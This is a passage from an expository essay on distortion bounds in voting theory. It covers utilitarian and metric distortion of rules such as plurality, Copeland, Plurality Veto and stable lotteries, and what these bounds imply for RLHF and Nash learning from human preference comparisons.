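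Let W be the average utility of the best alternative and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m the number of points each person hands out. The best alternative receives at least W points per person, so the second half of the rule picks it with probability at least W/H. The rule's average utility is then at least

½ · (1/m) + ½ · (W²/H) ≥ W/√(mH),

where the last step uses the fact that an average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product. The distortion is at most √(mH). For 100 alternatives, that is about 23, compared with 100 for blind choice.

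They also proved that no rule can guarantee distortion below the order of √m. Suppose the population is split into √m equal groups, each with its own favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of these favourites a probability of 1/√m or less. Suppose the group behind that favourite values nothing else, and everyone else is indifferent between all the alternatives. That favourite then averages a utility of at least 1/√m, while the lottery averages at most 2/m, so the distortion is at least √m/2.

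*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) matched this limit with a rule based on committees, which are sets of k alternatives. A stable lottery is a random choice of committee such that, for every alternative a, the expected share of people who prefer a to every member of the committee is at most 1/k. Earlier work showed that one exists for every profile. Half of the time, the new rule again chooses an alternative uniformly at random. Otherwise, it draws a committee of √m alternatives from a stable lottery and returns one of its members at random.

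The proof is short. Take the best alternative a*, with average utility W. Anyone who likes some committee member at least as much as a* gets at least their utility for a* from the committee as a whole. Everyone else may get nothing, which costs at most 1 each, and on average they make up at most 1/k of the population. The members' average utilities therefore add up to at least W − 1/k in expectation. Write S₁ for the average utility of a random member and S₂ for that of a uniformly random alternative, which is at least 1/m. With k = √m,

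√m · S₁ ≥ W − 1/√m ≥ W − √m · S₂.

Hence S₁ + S₂ ≥ W/√m. The rule achieves half of S₁ + S₂, so its distortion is at most 2√m. This bound holds whenever no utility exceeds 1 and each person's utilities add up to at least 1. It therefore covers unit-sum, unit-range and approval utilities, where approval means that each person values every alternative at 0 or 1 and approves of at least one.

The committee is chosen to represent voters, even though the aim is welfare, because a rule that neglects the favourites of a large group risks a large loss if that group cares about the outcome and the others don't. The newer rule isn't obviously an improvement when there are few alternatives, because the older bound of √(mH) is smaller than the newer bound of 2√m for up to 30 alternatives.

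| Rule | Worst-case distortion, unit-sum |
|---|---|
| Borda, Copeland, maximal lotteries | infinite |
| Plurality | order m² (best for a deterministic rule) |
| Random dictatorship | order m√m |
| Uniform random choice | m |
| Harmonic rule | order √(m log m) |
| Stable lottery rule | order √m (best possible) |

### When utilities depend on known features

Even √m is very large for a language model, because m, the number of possible responses, is enormous. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik replace m with the number of features, d. As in the linear reward models above, a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of its features. Here each response's features are non-negative and add up to 1, as do each person's weights. They also assume that every person's weights are a weighted average of the available responses' feature lists, which ensures that nobody values all responses at zero.

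Plurality still does badly here because many near-identical responses can split the vote. Its distortion is of order d times the number of responses or voters, whichever is smaller. The proposed repair selects the highest-scoring response on each feature, then holds a plurality vote among these finalists, of which there are at most d. Each person has a weight of at least 1/d on some feature, and some finalist scores at least 1/d on that feature, so each person values their favourite finalist at 1/d² or more. The winner gets at least 1/d of the votes, so its average utility is at least 1/d³ and the rule's distortion is at most d³. No deterministic rule can have distortion of lower order than d², because the model includes the unit-sum setting as the special case where each response has a single feature of its own.

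Randomisation helps here too, and the stable lottery argument carries over with one change. Uniform choice no longer guarantees anything, since most of the responses might be bad, so Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik instead use a lottery whose average features are as close as possible, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to a list of equal values. That lottery gives everybody a utility of at least 1/d, and with committees of √d responses the distortion falls to at most 2√d. If the rule has access to rankings but not to features, a version with larger committees still achieves distortion of order d. It is an open question whether any deterministic rule without access to the features has distortion bounded in terms of d.

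The linear model also handles copies better. Under unit-sum, someone who values B at 1 and everything else at 0 has to give B and an exact copy of it 1/2 each, so their utility for B halves just because a developer sampled the same answer twice. In the linear model, a copy has the same features and therefore the same utility, and adding it leaves all other utilities unchanged. However, the model requires fairly strong assumptions. Weights can't be negative, so nobody can dislike a feature, and representing a dislike of long answers requires a separate feature for brevity. The bounds also hold only if a short list of known features determines what people want.

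### Does the test favour the wrong rules?

The table above is a problem for anyone who wants to use distortion to choose a voting rule. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, point out that plurality ignores most of the ranking and lets a losing candidate change the winner by splitting the vote (the spoiler effect). Yet plurality has the best possible distortion for a deterministic rule, while Copeland and Borda, which most theorists prefer, have unbounded distortion. Alipour and Goyal think such findings have limited distortion's influence on the design of real elections.

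In the four-alternative profile, Borda and Copeland fail only if every voter considers their second choice worthless. Plurality's guarantee holds because, under unit-sum, a voter's favourite must be worth at least 1/m to them, which is all a ranking proves about intensity. Worst-case analysis therefore favours rules that protect against extreme utilities, even when they discard information that would help with ordinary ones. Alipour and Goyal show that Copeland and Borda do better than plurality once rankings are noisy, and a similar reversal occurs when utilities come from distances.

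A rule can also be judged by its distortion on the actual profile instead of on its worst profile. The instance-optimal rule computes the lottery with the lowest distortion on the actual profile. Boutilier and colleagues showed that a linear program can do this, and Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, found a much smaller program for unit-sum utilities. They prove that there is always a worst case in which each person values their top r alternatives at 1/r each and the rest at zero, with r varying from person to person. Any unit-sum utilities are a mixture of such patterns. For example, utilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 20% of (1, 0, 0), 20% of (½, ½, 0) and 60% of (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). For a fixed rival and a trial value of the distortion, the program therefore only has to check m patterns for each person separately.

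The same result gives a fast way to compute the distortion of any other rule's output on a given profile, so a developer can keep a familiar rule and still find out how much utility it could lose. For up to five alternatives, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues computed the exact distortion of several rules that choose each alternative with probability proportional to its score. The rules that did best were not those with the best asymptotic bounds, so exact figures matter when m is small.

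### Can one person's utility be added to another's?

A more basic objection, which none of this answers, is that averaging utilities assumes a unit of utility means the same for everybody. Rankings can't establish this, because doubling all of someone's utilities leaves their ranking unchanged. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison, and normalisation deals with it by assuming a common scale. Unit-range normalisation gives the gap between a person's best and worst responses the same weight for everyone, whether the worst response would seriously harm them or is just slightly too formal.

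The usual defence of putting everyone's utilities on the same scale is that it gives people equal influence, much like one person, one vote. This is a reasonable principle of fairness, but it makes distortion a loss relative to an agreed convention, which may differ from the loss in how well off people are. The choice of convention can matter a great deal. In the running example, switching from unit-range to unit-sum reverses the order of A and B.

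A ratio also needs a meaningful zero. If every utility in the unit-range calculation were higher by 1, nobody's preferences or their strength would change, but the distortion of returning A would fall from 1.96 to 200/151, or about 1.32. Some papers therefore study regret, the difference between the two averages instead of their ratio. The worst-case regret is 0.49 for A and 0.02 for B, regardless of where the zero is. Regret still requires a common scale, though, and under unit-sum A does slightly better on regret, as it does on distortion, with a worst case of 0.49 compared with 0.51 for B.

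According to Anshelevich and colleagues, a deterministic rule that can ask each person for their utility for one alternative, as well as their ranking, can reduce the distortion from order m² to order m. The distortion falls to order √m if the number of questions per person grows like log m, and to a constant if it grows like log² m. These bounds hold without normalisation, but the rules take the reported numbers at face value and add them up, so the questionnaire has to produce numbers that are comparable between people. People also find numbers harder to give than rankings, which is the main reason for collecting rankings.

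In the running example, asking each of the 51 one question would be enough to identify the best response, at least on the unit-range scale: if A is worth 1 to you and C is worth 0, what is B worth? If the answers average more than 0.04, B is the best response. Otherwise, A is.

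## What changes when disagreement is measured as distance?

Many of the worst cases in the previous section depend on extreme utilities. Metric distortion rules out many of these cases by treating people and alternatives as points in a common space. The distance between a person and an alternative measures how much they disagree, and everyone ranks closer alternatives higher. In politics, one axis might run from liberal to conservative. For a chatbot's responses, the axes might be length, formality or caution.

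The voting rule sees the rankings and knows nothing about the space or anyone's position in it. Distances can't be negative, they are the same in both directions, and they obey the triangle inequality: going from x to z directly is never longer than going through y. Different points may lie at distance zero. Since costs are bad, the ratio is inverted. The metric distortion of an output is the largest value, over all distances that fit the rankings, of

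(average cost of the output) / (average cost of the best alternative).

Anshelevich and colleagues date the model to 2015. It needs no normalisation because a common space already puts everyone's costs on the same scale, as Shah (2026) points out in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*.

### One inequality

Most of the simple bounds follow from one fact. If a share p of people prefers X to Y, then

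cost(X) ≤ (2/p − 1) · cost(Y).

To prove it, write D for the distance between X and Y.

- People who prefer X pay no more for X than for Y. Everyone else pays at most D more, by the triangle inequality. So cost(X) ≤ cost(Y) + (1 − p)D.
- People who prefer X are at least as close to X as to Y, and their two distances add up to at least D. Their distance to Y is therefore at least D/2. They make up a share p of the population, so cost(Y) ≥ pD/2, which means that D ≤ 2 · cost(Y)/p.

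Substituting the second bound into the first gives a factor of 1 + 2(1 − p)/p, which equals 2/p − 1.

X's total distance from the population is at most 1.22 times that of another alternative if 90% of people prefer X to it, 2 times if two thirds do, 3 times if half do, and 19 times if only 10% do. At least half of people prefer a Condorcet winner to every other alternative, including the best one, so its metric distortion is at most 3. In the four-alternative profile of the previous section, Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule could lose all of the achievable utility by returning X. Two thirds of people in that profile prefer X to each rival, so in the metric model X's total distance is at most twice that of the best alternative.

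No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3. Suppose two people disagree about two alternatives, X and Y, that lie 2 units apart. If the rule returns X, the person who prefers X may be halfway between the alternatives, while the other person is exactly at Y. The total distance to Y is then 1 + 0 and the total distance to X is 1 + 2, three times as much. If the rule returns Y, the positions can be reversed, and the ratio is again 3. A coin toss gives an average total distance of 2 in either case, against an optimum of 1, and any other lottery does worse in one of the two cases. So no randomised rule can guarantee a distortion below 2.

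### The running example again

Choosing A is worst when the 49 are at B and the 51 are halfway between A and B. Choosing B is worst when the 51 are at A and the 49 are halfway between. In both cases C can be at the same point as B, which is consistent with everyone's ranking.

| Output | Metric distortion |
|---|---|
| A (plurality, Copeland, maximal lotteries) | 2.92 |
| B (Borda) | 3.08 |
| C | 4.92 |
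| Random dictatorship | 2.02 |
| Best possible lottery | 2.00 (52% A, 48% B) |

In the metric model, A is slightly safer than B, as it was under unit-sum utilities but not under unit-range utilities. The 49 voters rank C between B and A, but C may be right next to B, so their ranking of C doesn't show how far A is from B, and only the 51 to 49 split distinguishes the two.

That is a weak reason to prefer A, and the two figures would swap if two of the 51 voters changed sides. That change would reverse the verdict of Condorcet consistency but move the metric bound by only about 5%.

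The figure for C, which everyone ranks below B, is more surprising, since its utilitarian distortion was infinite. Under metric distortion, A limits how far away C can be. The 51 prefer A to B, so if they are close to B, they must also be close to A. The 49 prefer C to A, so C is no further from them than A is. In the worst case, the 49 are at B, with A and C each one unit away from them, and the 51 are halfway between A and B, 1.5 units from C. The total distance from voters is then 25.5 for B and 125.5 for C. Moderate metric distortion therefore doesn't guarantee Pareto efficiency.

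### How familiar rules do

A plurality winner has at least 1/m of the first-place votes, so at least 1/m of the people prefer it to any given rival. By the inequality, its distortion is then at most 2m − 1. This bound is tight, as shown by placing all the other alternatives and their supporters at one point and the winner's supporters halfway between that point and the winner.

Borda has the same bound. Suppose X is the Borda winner and a share p of people prefers it to Y. X gains at most m − 1 points on Y from each of those people and loses at least one point to Y on every other ballot. X can win only if p(m − 1) ≥ 1 − p, so p must be at least 1/m. When all responses are equally common in its data, unconstrained RLHF returns the Borda winner, so it has this bound too.

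Copeland does much better. Ignoring ties, its winner W either beats any given rival Y directly or beats something that beats Y. Otherwise Y would beat W and everything W beats, so Y would have more wins. Applying the inequality twice gives a bound of 9, and analyzing the two steps together lowers it to 5, because they can't both be at their worst at once. C in the running example nearly reaches 5, because 49% of ballots rank C above A and 51% rank A above B.

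For random dictatorship, the proof takes one line. Let Y be the best alternative, let i and j be any two people, and let j's favourite be T. Going from i to T through Y and j gives

d(i, T) ≤ d(i, Y) + d(Y, j) + d(j, T) ≤ d(i, Y) + 2 · d(j, Y),

because j is at least as close to T as to Y. Averaging over i and j gives at most three times Y's cost. When i and j are the same person the cost of T is no more than that of Y, and accounting for this lowers the bound to 3 − 2/n for n people.

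| Rule | Worst-case metric distortion |
|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda | 2m − 1 |
| Ranked pairs | order √m |
| Single transferable vote | at most order log m |
| Copeland | 5 |
| Plurality Veto | 3 (best for a deterministic rule) |
| Maximal lotteries | 3 |
| Random dictatorship | 3 − 2/n |

Single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first-place votes. Ranked pairs accepts majority verdicts from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. "Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences", which introduced metric distortion, conjectured that ranked pairs would achieve a distortion of 3. The conjecture is true for up to four alternatives but false in general.

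The table nearly turns the utilitarian one upside down, with plurality now among the worst rules and Copeland and maximal lotteries among the better ones. (These figures assume exact rankings; *Metric distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) studies noisy ones.)

### Plurality Veto

For five years, nobody knew whether a deterministic rule could achieve a distortion of 3. Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules*, proved a bound of 2 + √5, or about 4.24. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, achieved 3 with a rule called Plurality Matching. It chooses an alternative W for which people can be arranged in pairs (i, j), each person serving once as i and once as j, so that in every pair i likes W at least as much as j's favourite. The hard part was proving that such an alternative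 always exists.

Kizilkaya and Kempe introduced a simpler rule, Plurality Veto, in 2022. Each alternative starts with one point for each person who ranks it first. People then take turns removing one point from the alternative they like least among those that still have points. There are as many points as people, so the last person removes the last point, and the alternative that loses it wins.

In the running example, A starts with 51 points, B with 49 and C with none. Supporters of A veto B, and supporters of B veto A. Only 49 people want to veto A while B still has points, so B runs out of points first, whatever the order of the vetoes, and A wins. With more alternatives, the order can affect the result.

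The process also supplies the required pairing. The winner W has points until the very end, so whenever i vetoes an alternative T, i likes W at least as much as T. Each alternative receives exactly as many vetoes as it has first places. We can therefore pair each person who vetoes T with a different person j whose favourite is T. The same detour as before gives

d(i, W) ≤ d(i, T) ≤ d(i, Y) + 2 · d(j, Y)

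for any alternative Y. Each person appears once as i and once as j, so adding up these inequalities bounds W's cost by three times Y's.

### Lotteries that beat 3

The best known distortion for randomised rules stayed at 3 for longer. Deterministic rules, rules that use only people's first choices, and rules that use only pairwise shares can't guarantee less than 3. Mixing random dictatorship with maximal lotteries doesn't help either, because both can do badly on the same profile.

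Suppose 49 of a hundred people rank Y first and X second. Each of the other 51 has a favourite of their own, then ranks X, then Y, then everyone else's favourites. X is the Condorcet winner, so maximal lotteries select it. The following distances fit the rankings. The 49 are at Y, and 2 units from everything else. The 51 are 1 unit from their own favourite, from X and from Y, and 3 units from one another's favourites. The total distance from all hundred people is 51 to Y, 149 to X, and 249 to each of the 51 individual favourites. The expected total distance is therefore 2.92 times the minimum under maximal lotteries and 2.98 times the minimum under random dictatorship.

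In *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) proved that maximal lotteries have a distortion close to 3 only if nearly half of the people are tightly clustered around the best alternative, as the 49 are here. If clearly more than half of the people then prefer one alternative to another, somebody in the cluster must agree, so the preferred one can't be much further from the optimum than the other. Their second rule, RaDiUS, uses this to do well on such profiles. It first discards alternatives with too little support, then returns a random person's favourite among the rest.

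An alternative survives if it has enough support against every rival, either directly or through an intermediate alternative. In the example, the 51 individual favourites have one supporter each and drop out. With a suitable threshold, X and Y survive. RaDiUS then picks Y with probability 49% and X with 51%, for a ratio of 1.98. RaDiUS also does badly on some profiles, but not on those where maximal lotteries do badly, and a suitable mixture of the two keeps the ratio at or below 2.753 on every profile.

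*An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (Frank, August 2026) replaced RaDiUS with a lottery based on vetoes, called Integrated Veto. All voters veto continuously and at the same time, and each alternative's probability is proportional to its average score during the process. Mixing this lottery equally with maximal lotteries guarantees distortion of at most 2.5. Ye found the same rule independently.

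The proof is short once one accepts a test due to Charikar and colleagues. For any set I of alternatives, let ℓ be the probability that a random person prefers everything in I to the alternative the lottery draws. For each member of I, take the share of people who rank something outside I above it, and let q be the smallest of these shares. If ℓ ≤ λq for every I, the lottery's distortion is at most 1 + 2λ. (Here λ is just a bound, not the weight of a divergence penalty.)

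Maximal lotteries satisfy ℓ ≤ min(q, ½), and Integrated Veto satisfies ℓ ≤ q². For either rule, guaranteeing ℓ ≤ λq for every q requires λ = 1, which gives a distortion of 3. But Integrated Veto requires λ near 1 only when q is close to 1, and there maximal lotteries keep ℓ at or below ½. An equal mixture of the two rules therefore does better. Its ℓ is at most ½q² + ½min(q, ½), which never exceeds ¾q, so λ = ¾ and the distortion is at most 2.5. Frank also constructed profiles on which the mixture's distortion gets arbitrarily close to 2.5, so going lower required another rule.

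The next improvements came from the stable lotteries used in the previous section to limit the loss of utility. In the version used here, one alternative, the challenger, competes with k alternatives drawn independently from a lottery. The lottery is stable if no challenger has a probability above 1/(k + 1) of being a random person's favourite among them. For k = 1 this is a maximal lottery, and as k grows it approaches random dictatorship. In the running example, the probability of A is 100% for k = 1, 53% for k = 2, and close to 51% for large k.

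In *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) proved that stable lotteries with k = 2 or k = 3 have a distortion of 7/3 without any mixing. Shah chose the number of draws at random from 1, 2, 9 and 10 and got a distortion of 2.1441. Cai and colleagues went further by letting the challenger's chance of winning be any increasing function of the share of the lottery it beats in a person's ranking.

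| Guarantee | Rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Random dictatorship | Anshelevich and Postl; Feldman, Fiat and Golomb |
| 2.753 | Maximal lotteries mixed with RaDiUS | Charikar and colleagues |
| 2.5 | Maximal lotteries mixed with Integrated Veto | Frank; Ye |
| 2.1441 | Stable lottery with a random number of draws | Shah |
| 2.1248 | Generalised stable lottery | Cai and colleagues |

The lowest distortion proved achievable so far is 2.1248. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) cites the same work for 2.13713, the bound in that work's first version. Charikar and Ramakrishnan proved in 2022 that no rule can get below about 2.1126, so the current bound can improve by at most 0.013. Generalised stable lotteries can't close this gap entirely, since none can get below 2.1232.

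Language models did much of this mathematics. Shah obtained all his proofs by guiding GPT-5.6 Sol, and verified them himself. Cai and colleagues credit GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with the main ideas of their analysis, and the last step in proving their upper bound is a computer check.

### What pairwise shares hide

Both RLHF and Nash learning use only the share of people who prefer one response to another. In the metric model, this restriction limits what they can guarantee, even with unlimited data. Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala proved in 2017 that no rule that uses only these shares, randomised or not, can guarantee a distortion below 3.

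Suppose there are m responses and every pair splits the population in half. Any lottery gives some response Y a probability of at most 1/m. These even splits are compatible with half of the people ranking Y first and the other half ranking it last, with their preferences among the remaining responses cancelling out. Suppose also that all the other responses lie at one point, 2 units from Y, and that the people who rank Y first are at Y while the rest are halfway between the two points. The average distance from people to Y is then ½, and to every other response it is 1½. The lottery's distortion is therefore at least 3 − 2/m, or 2.98 for a hundred responses.

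Full rankings would make Y easy to identify immediately, because half of the ballots put it first. Random dictatorship would return Y half the time and have a ratio of 2. Pairwise shares aren't enough to identify Y, since they would be the same if half of the people loved any other response instead.

Maximal lotteries have a metric distortion of 3, so unconstrained Nash learning is the best possible method of this kind by the metric test. Deterministic rules that see only pairwise shares can't match it. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) puts the best distortion they can achieve between 3.1128 and 3.9312. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) narrows the range to between 3.1828 and 3.8284, and gives a rule that guarantees about 3.33 for five or six alternatives.

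The lower bound uses a single table of pairwise shares for 17 alternatives. For each alternative, there is a population that produces this table and in which that alternative's total distance from the voters is at least 3.1828 times the minimum. A deterministic rule that uses only the table must pick the same alternative for all these populations, so its choice is at least that far from optimal in one of them.

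How much people report makes a large difference for randomised rules:

| What the rule sees | Best guarantee with randomisation |
|---|---|
| Only which response wins each majority vote | 4 |
| The share preferring each response in every pair | 3 |
| Aggregate rankings of every three responses | 7/3 |
| Everybody's full ranking | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

The common practice of keeping only the majority verdict on each pair therefore raises the lowest distortion a rule can guarantee from 3 to 4. Moving from pairs to triples lowers it to 7/3, and the rule that achieves this uses only how often each response is the favourite of the three. Choosing a favourite from three is barely more work for an evaluator than choosing from two. For longer lists, such as those OpenAI's labellers ranked, Charikar and colleagues similarly suggest rules that use only the best and worst response in each list.

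These limits apply when only the aggregate pairwise shares are known. A dataset that records who gave each answer may contain more information. RaDiUS, for example, uses the pairwise shares plus the complete ranking of one randomly chosen person, so a developer could run it by collecting the usual pairwise comparisons and one such ranking for each prompt. Ordinary training losses discard information about who gave each answer, because they sum over comparisons without linking those from the same evaluator.

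### Is drawing a ballot really that good?

Random dictatorship uses only one person's first choice, yet its guarantee is slightly better than that of the best deterministic rule, and it does far better on the running example. One could reasonably take this as evidence against the test.

Two rules can have the same worst-case distortion and differ greatly on other profiles. Suppose a hundred people each have a different favourite and all rank the same alternative second. For any rival, 99 of them prefer that compromise, so its metric distortion is at most 1.02. Random dictatorship never selects it and has a distortion of 2.98 on this profile. Distortion clearly separates the two outputs here, but comparing the rules only by their worst cases misses the difference.

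The ratio also describes an average over draws. If one person in a hundred has an eccentric favourite, random dictatorship picks it 1% of the time, and its total distance from the voters may be 199 times that of the best alternative. Many people would find that risk unacceptable in an election held once. A language model draws a new response in every conversation, so the average describes its overall performance fairly well, although each user still gets whichever response is drawn.

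A deterministic guarantee applies to the actual outcome, which is one reason to accept a slightly higher distortion bound. Some lotteries offer a weaker version of this protection. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* that any alternative a maximal lottery might return has a distortion below 8.124.

They also asked how much randomness is needed to get distortion below 3. Their rule publishes a fixed-length list of alternatives, possibly with repeats, and draws one entry with equal probability. They proved that some constant length suffices, however many people and alternatives there are. Jia and Peng (2026), in *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting*, showed that 164 entries are enough and that distortion approaches 2.5 as the list gets longer. With 10,000 entries, their bound is about 2.61.

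Jia and Peng sample the list from the mixture of maximal lotteries and Integrated Veto, after first removing the alternatives that the veto process eliminates early. Without this step, a terrible alternative to which Integrated Veto gives a tiny probability could end up on the list, and each entry on a list of K has a probability of at least 1/K. Cai and colleagues conjecture that a list of two is enough to bring distortion below 3, though it can't guarantee less than 7/3.

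### What the triangle inequality rules out

Every profile of rankings fits some set of distances, so the metric model restricts only how strongly people feel, and comparison data can't be used to test it. We can construct these distances by placing each person between 1 and 2 away from every alternative, with the distances increasing in the order of their ranking. Any indirect route from a person to an alternative then has at least three legs of length 1 or more, which makes it longer than the direct distance, so the triangle inequality holds.

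Measuring disagreement as distance can be a severe restriction. If responses X and Y are a distance D apart, nobody can lose more than D by getting one instead of the other. Each person's distances to X and Y also add up to at least D. So if one person has a lot at stake between X and Y, everyone else must be fairly dissatisfied with at least one of them.

Real preferences can easily violate this. Suppose two answers to a question about a painkiller are identical, except that one warns about a dangerous interaction with another drug. Most readers don't take the other drug, so they find both answers excellent. For the few who do, the warning might save their lives. The metric model can't represent this, because if any reader is at nearly zero distance from both answers, the answers are nearly at the same point, and the readers at risk must be nearly indifferent too. Normalised utilities can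 represent it, and cases like this make their bounds much worse.

The model also cannot easily represent a voter who cares ten times more than others about everything, because multiplying that voter's distances by ten would usually break the triangle inequality.

Researchers don't usually claim that people literally occupy points in a space, though Charikar and colleagues, in their work on the barrier of 3, cite evidence that spatial models can describe real preferences more accurately than other models do. The more common defence is that a low-distortion rule must do well in every compatible space at once, which suggests that it won't behave unreasonably. I find this defence fairly convincing for differences of tone, length or political slant, where a response far from one person's taste is usually somewhat off for people whose tastes lie in between. I find it much less convincing where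 a detail matters greatly to a few people and not at all to the rest.

A developer who is unsure which model of disagreement fits the data may not have to choose one. According to Shah, rules optimised for one model can perform poorly in the other, but Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah have designed deterministic and randomised rules that are each close to optimal in both models.

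## How much average utility do RLHF and Nash learning lose?

The bounds so far assume that people always choose the response they rank higher. Real evaluators are less consistent, which helps because the frequency of their choices carries some information about how strongly they feel. Someone who barely prefers one response picks it only slightly more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues defined a version of distortion for such evaluators and used it to compare RLHF with Nash learning.

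### What noisy choices reveal

Return to the running example, but let the evaluators choose with β = 5. The discussion of the classical axioms gave two sets of utilities that fit the same rankings, and they now lead to different choices:

| | B is nearly as good as A for the 51 | B is much worse than A for the 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities of the 51 for A, B, C | 1, 0.9, 0 | 1, 0.1, 0 |
| Utilities of the 49 for A, B, C | 0, 1, 0.1 | 0, 0.2, 0.1 |
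| Average utility of A | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Average utility of B | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Share choosing A over B | 32% | 64% |
| Share choosing A over C | 69% | 69% |
| Share choosing B over C | 99% | 62% |

With exact choices, 51% would choose A over B in both cases. With noisy choices, B beats both other responses in the first case and A beats both in the second, so Nash learning returns the response with the higher average utility each time. RLHF also returns that response, regardless of the mix of responses in its data.

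If the probability of choosing x over y rose linearly with the difference in utility, the average win rate would reveal the exact difference between the average utilities of x and y, and this would always work. But the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out. At β = 5, the first 0.1 of a utility difference raises the probability of choosing the better response by 12 percentage points, and the last 0.1, from 0.9 to 1, raises it by less than half a point. Win rates therefore count many weak preferences too heavily relative to a few strong ones. Halpern and colleagues point out that any curve other than a straight line makes it impossible to identify the best response reliably from win rates, even when there are only two.

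### The model and its benchmark

Gölz and colleagues keep the earlier assumptions of one prompt, finitely many responses, unlimited data and utilities between 0 and 1. Each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, with their own utilities but the same β. The two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from a distribution μ (called D in the earlier Borda result), which gives every response positive probability.

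Training can't move the policy arbitrarily far from the reference policy π₀, so it would be unfair to compare the result with a response that π₀ almost never produces. Gölz and colleagues fix a limit τ and allow only policies π with KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ τ. Writing U(π) for the average utility of a policy's responses, the distortion of a training method is the largest value, over all populations, reference policies and limits, of

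U(best allowed policy) / U(policy the method returns).

The limit on distance from π₀ has to be set in advance. If the benchmark instead included only policies no further from π₀ than the one the method returned, a method that did no training would have a perfect distortion of 1.

A cap on divergence is equivalent to the usual penalty, so the upper bounds below also apply to the penalty, but in a weaker form. They guarantee only that the trained policy does well compared with policies that diverge no further from the reference policy than it does. When λ is very large, the policy barely moves, so this guarantees almost nothing.

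### Bounding a win rate by average utilities

The main bounds rest on a lemma that replaces the curve with straight lines. Let d be the difference in a person's utility between two responses. Two slopes matter:

- g = β/4 is the slope of σ(βd) at d = 0, where the curve is steepest.
- h = σ(β) − ½ is the slope of the straight line that joins the curve's values at d = 0 and d = 1.

For d between 0 and 1 the curve bends downwards, so it lies above that straight line and below the tangent at zero:

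h·d ≤ σ(βd) − ½ ≤ g·d.

The lemma states that for any responses x and y,

h·U(x) − g·U(y) ≤ P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ g·U(x) − h·U(y).

To prove the upper bound, take one person with utilities u(x) and u(y).

- If u(x) ≥ u(y), the person's probability of choosing x exceeds ½ by at most g·u(x) − g·u(y). Since g is at least h and u(y) isn't negative, this is at most g·u(x) − h·u(y).
- If u(x) < u(y), the probability falls short of ½ by at least h·(u(y) − u(x)). Its difference from ½ is therefore at most h·u(x) − h·u(y), which is again at most g·u(x) − h·u(y).

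Averaging over people gives the upper bound, and swapping x and y then gives the lower bound, because P(x ≻ y) = 1 − P(y ≻ x).

### The guarantee for Nash learning

Under a divergence limit, Nash learning looks for the allowed policy that does best against its worst allowed opponent. Both sides choose from the same set, so the argument for maximal lotteries still applies, and the solution π wins at least half the time against every allowed policy. One of these opponents is the policy π* with the highest average utility. Hence P(π ≻ π*) ≥ ½, and averaging the lemma over the responses of the two policies gives

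0 ≤ g·U(π) − h·U(π*).

The distortion of Nash learning is therefore at most

g/h = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Largest loss factor for Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest a way to judge a realistic value of β. If a person picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34. Nash learning would then deliver at least 43% of the highest achievable average utility.

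The bound doesn't depend on the number of responses, whereas with exact rankings even the best lottery's distortion grows with that number. It doesn't depend on μ either, because Nash learning uses the win rate for each pair and not how often the pair appears. Munos and colleagues listed lower sensitivity to the data distribution as an advantage of their method, and the theorem makes that claim precise. The proof only requires the set of allowed policies to be closed and convex, so the same bound holds for other measures of distance from the reference policy that meet this condition.

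The guarantee gets worse as evaluators become more reliable. A highly reliable evaluator chooses the better response nearly every time, whether the difference is large or modest, so the choice reveals little about how strongly they prefer it. If choices are exact, the bound is infinite, as it was for exact rankings. But noisier evaluators require more data, because with a finite sample an error term proportional to 1/β weakens the guarantee. A β ten times smaller requires roughly a hundred times as many people for the same precision.

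That error term also depends on the rarest response. With one comparison per person, the number of people has to be well above 1/p², where p is the smallest probability in μ. For a thousand equally common responses, this means more than a million comparisons for a single prompt. Developers collect far fewer, and rely on a preference model to generalise from other prompts and responses. If that model's predictions are wrong by at most e, the proof still gives U(π) ≥ (h/g)·U(π*) − e/g. At β = 5, an error of 5 percentage points lowers the guaranteed average utility by at most 0.04. But the predictions have to be that accurate for the responses the trained policy produces, which may be quite different from those that evaluators compared.

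### Why no rule does better with one comparison per person

Gölz and colleagues prove that g/h is the best possible guarantee when each person supplies one comparison. Let β = 5 and consider a hundred responses, one of which is special:

- About 2.5% of people value the special response at 1 and everything else at 0.
- The rest value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01.

The small group almost always chooses the special response over any other. The large group chooses it 48.75% of the time, because a utility difference of 0.01 hardly affects their choices. The small group's share of the population is set to 2.47% so that the special response wins exactly half of its comparisons. Each person values the other responses equally, so comparisons between those also split evenly. Yet the special response has an average utility of 0.0247, which is 2.53 times the 0.0098 of each other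 response.

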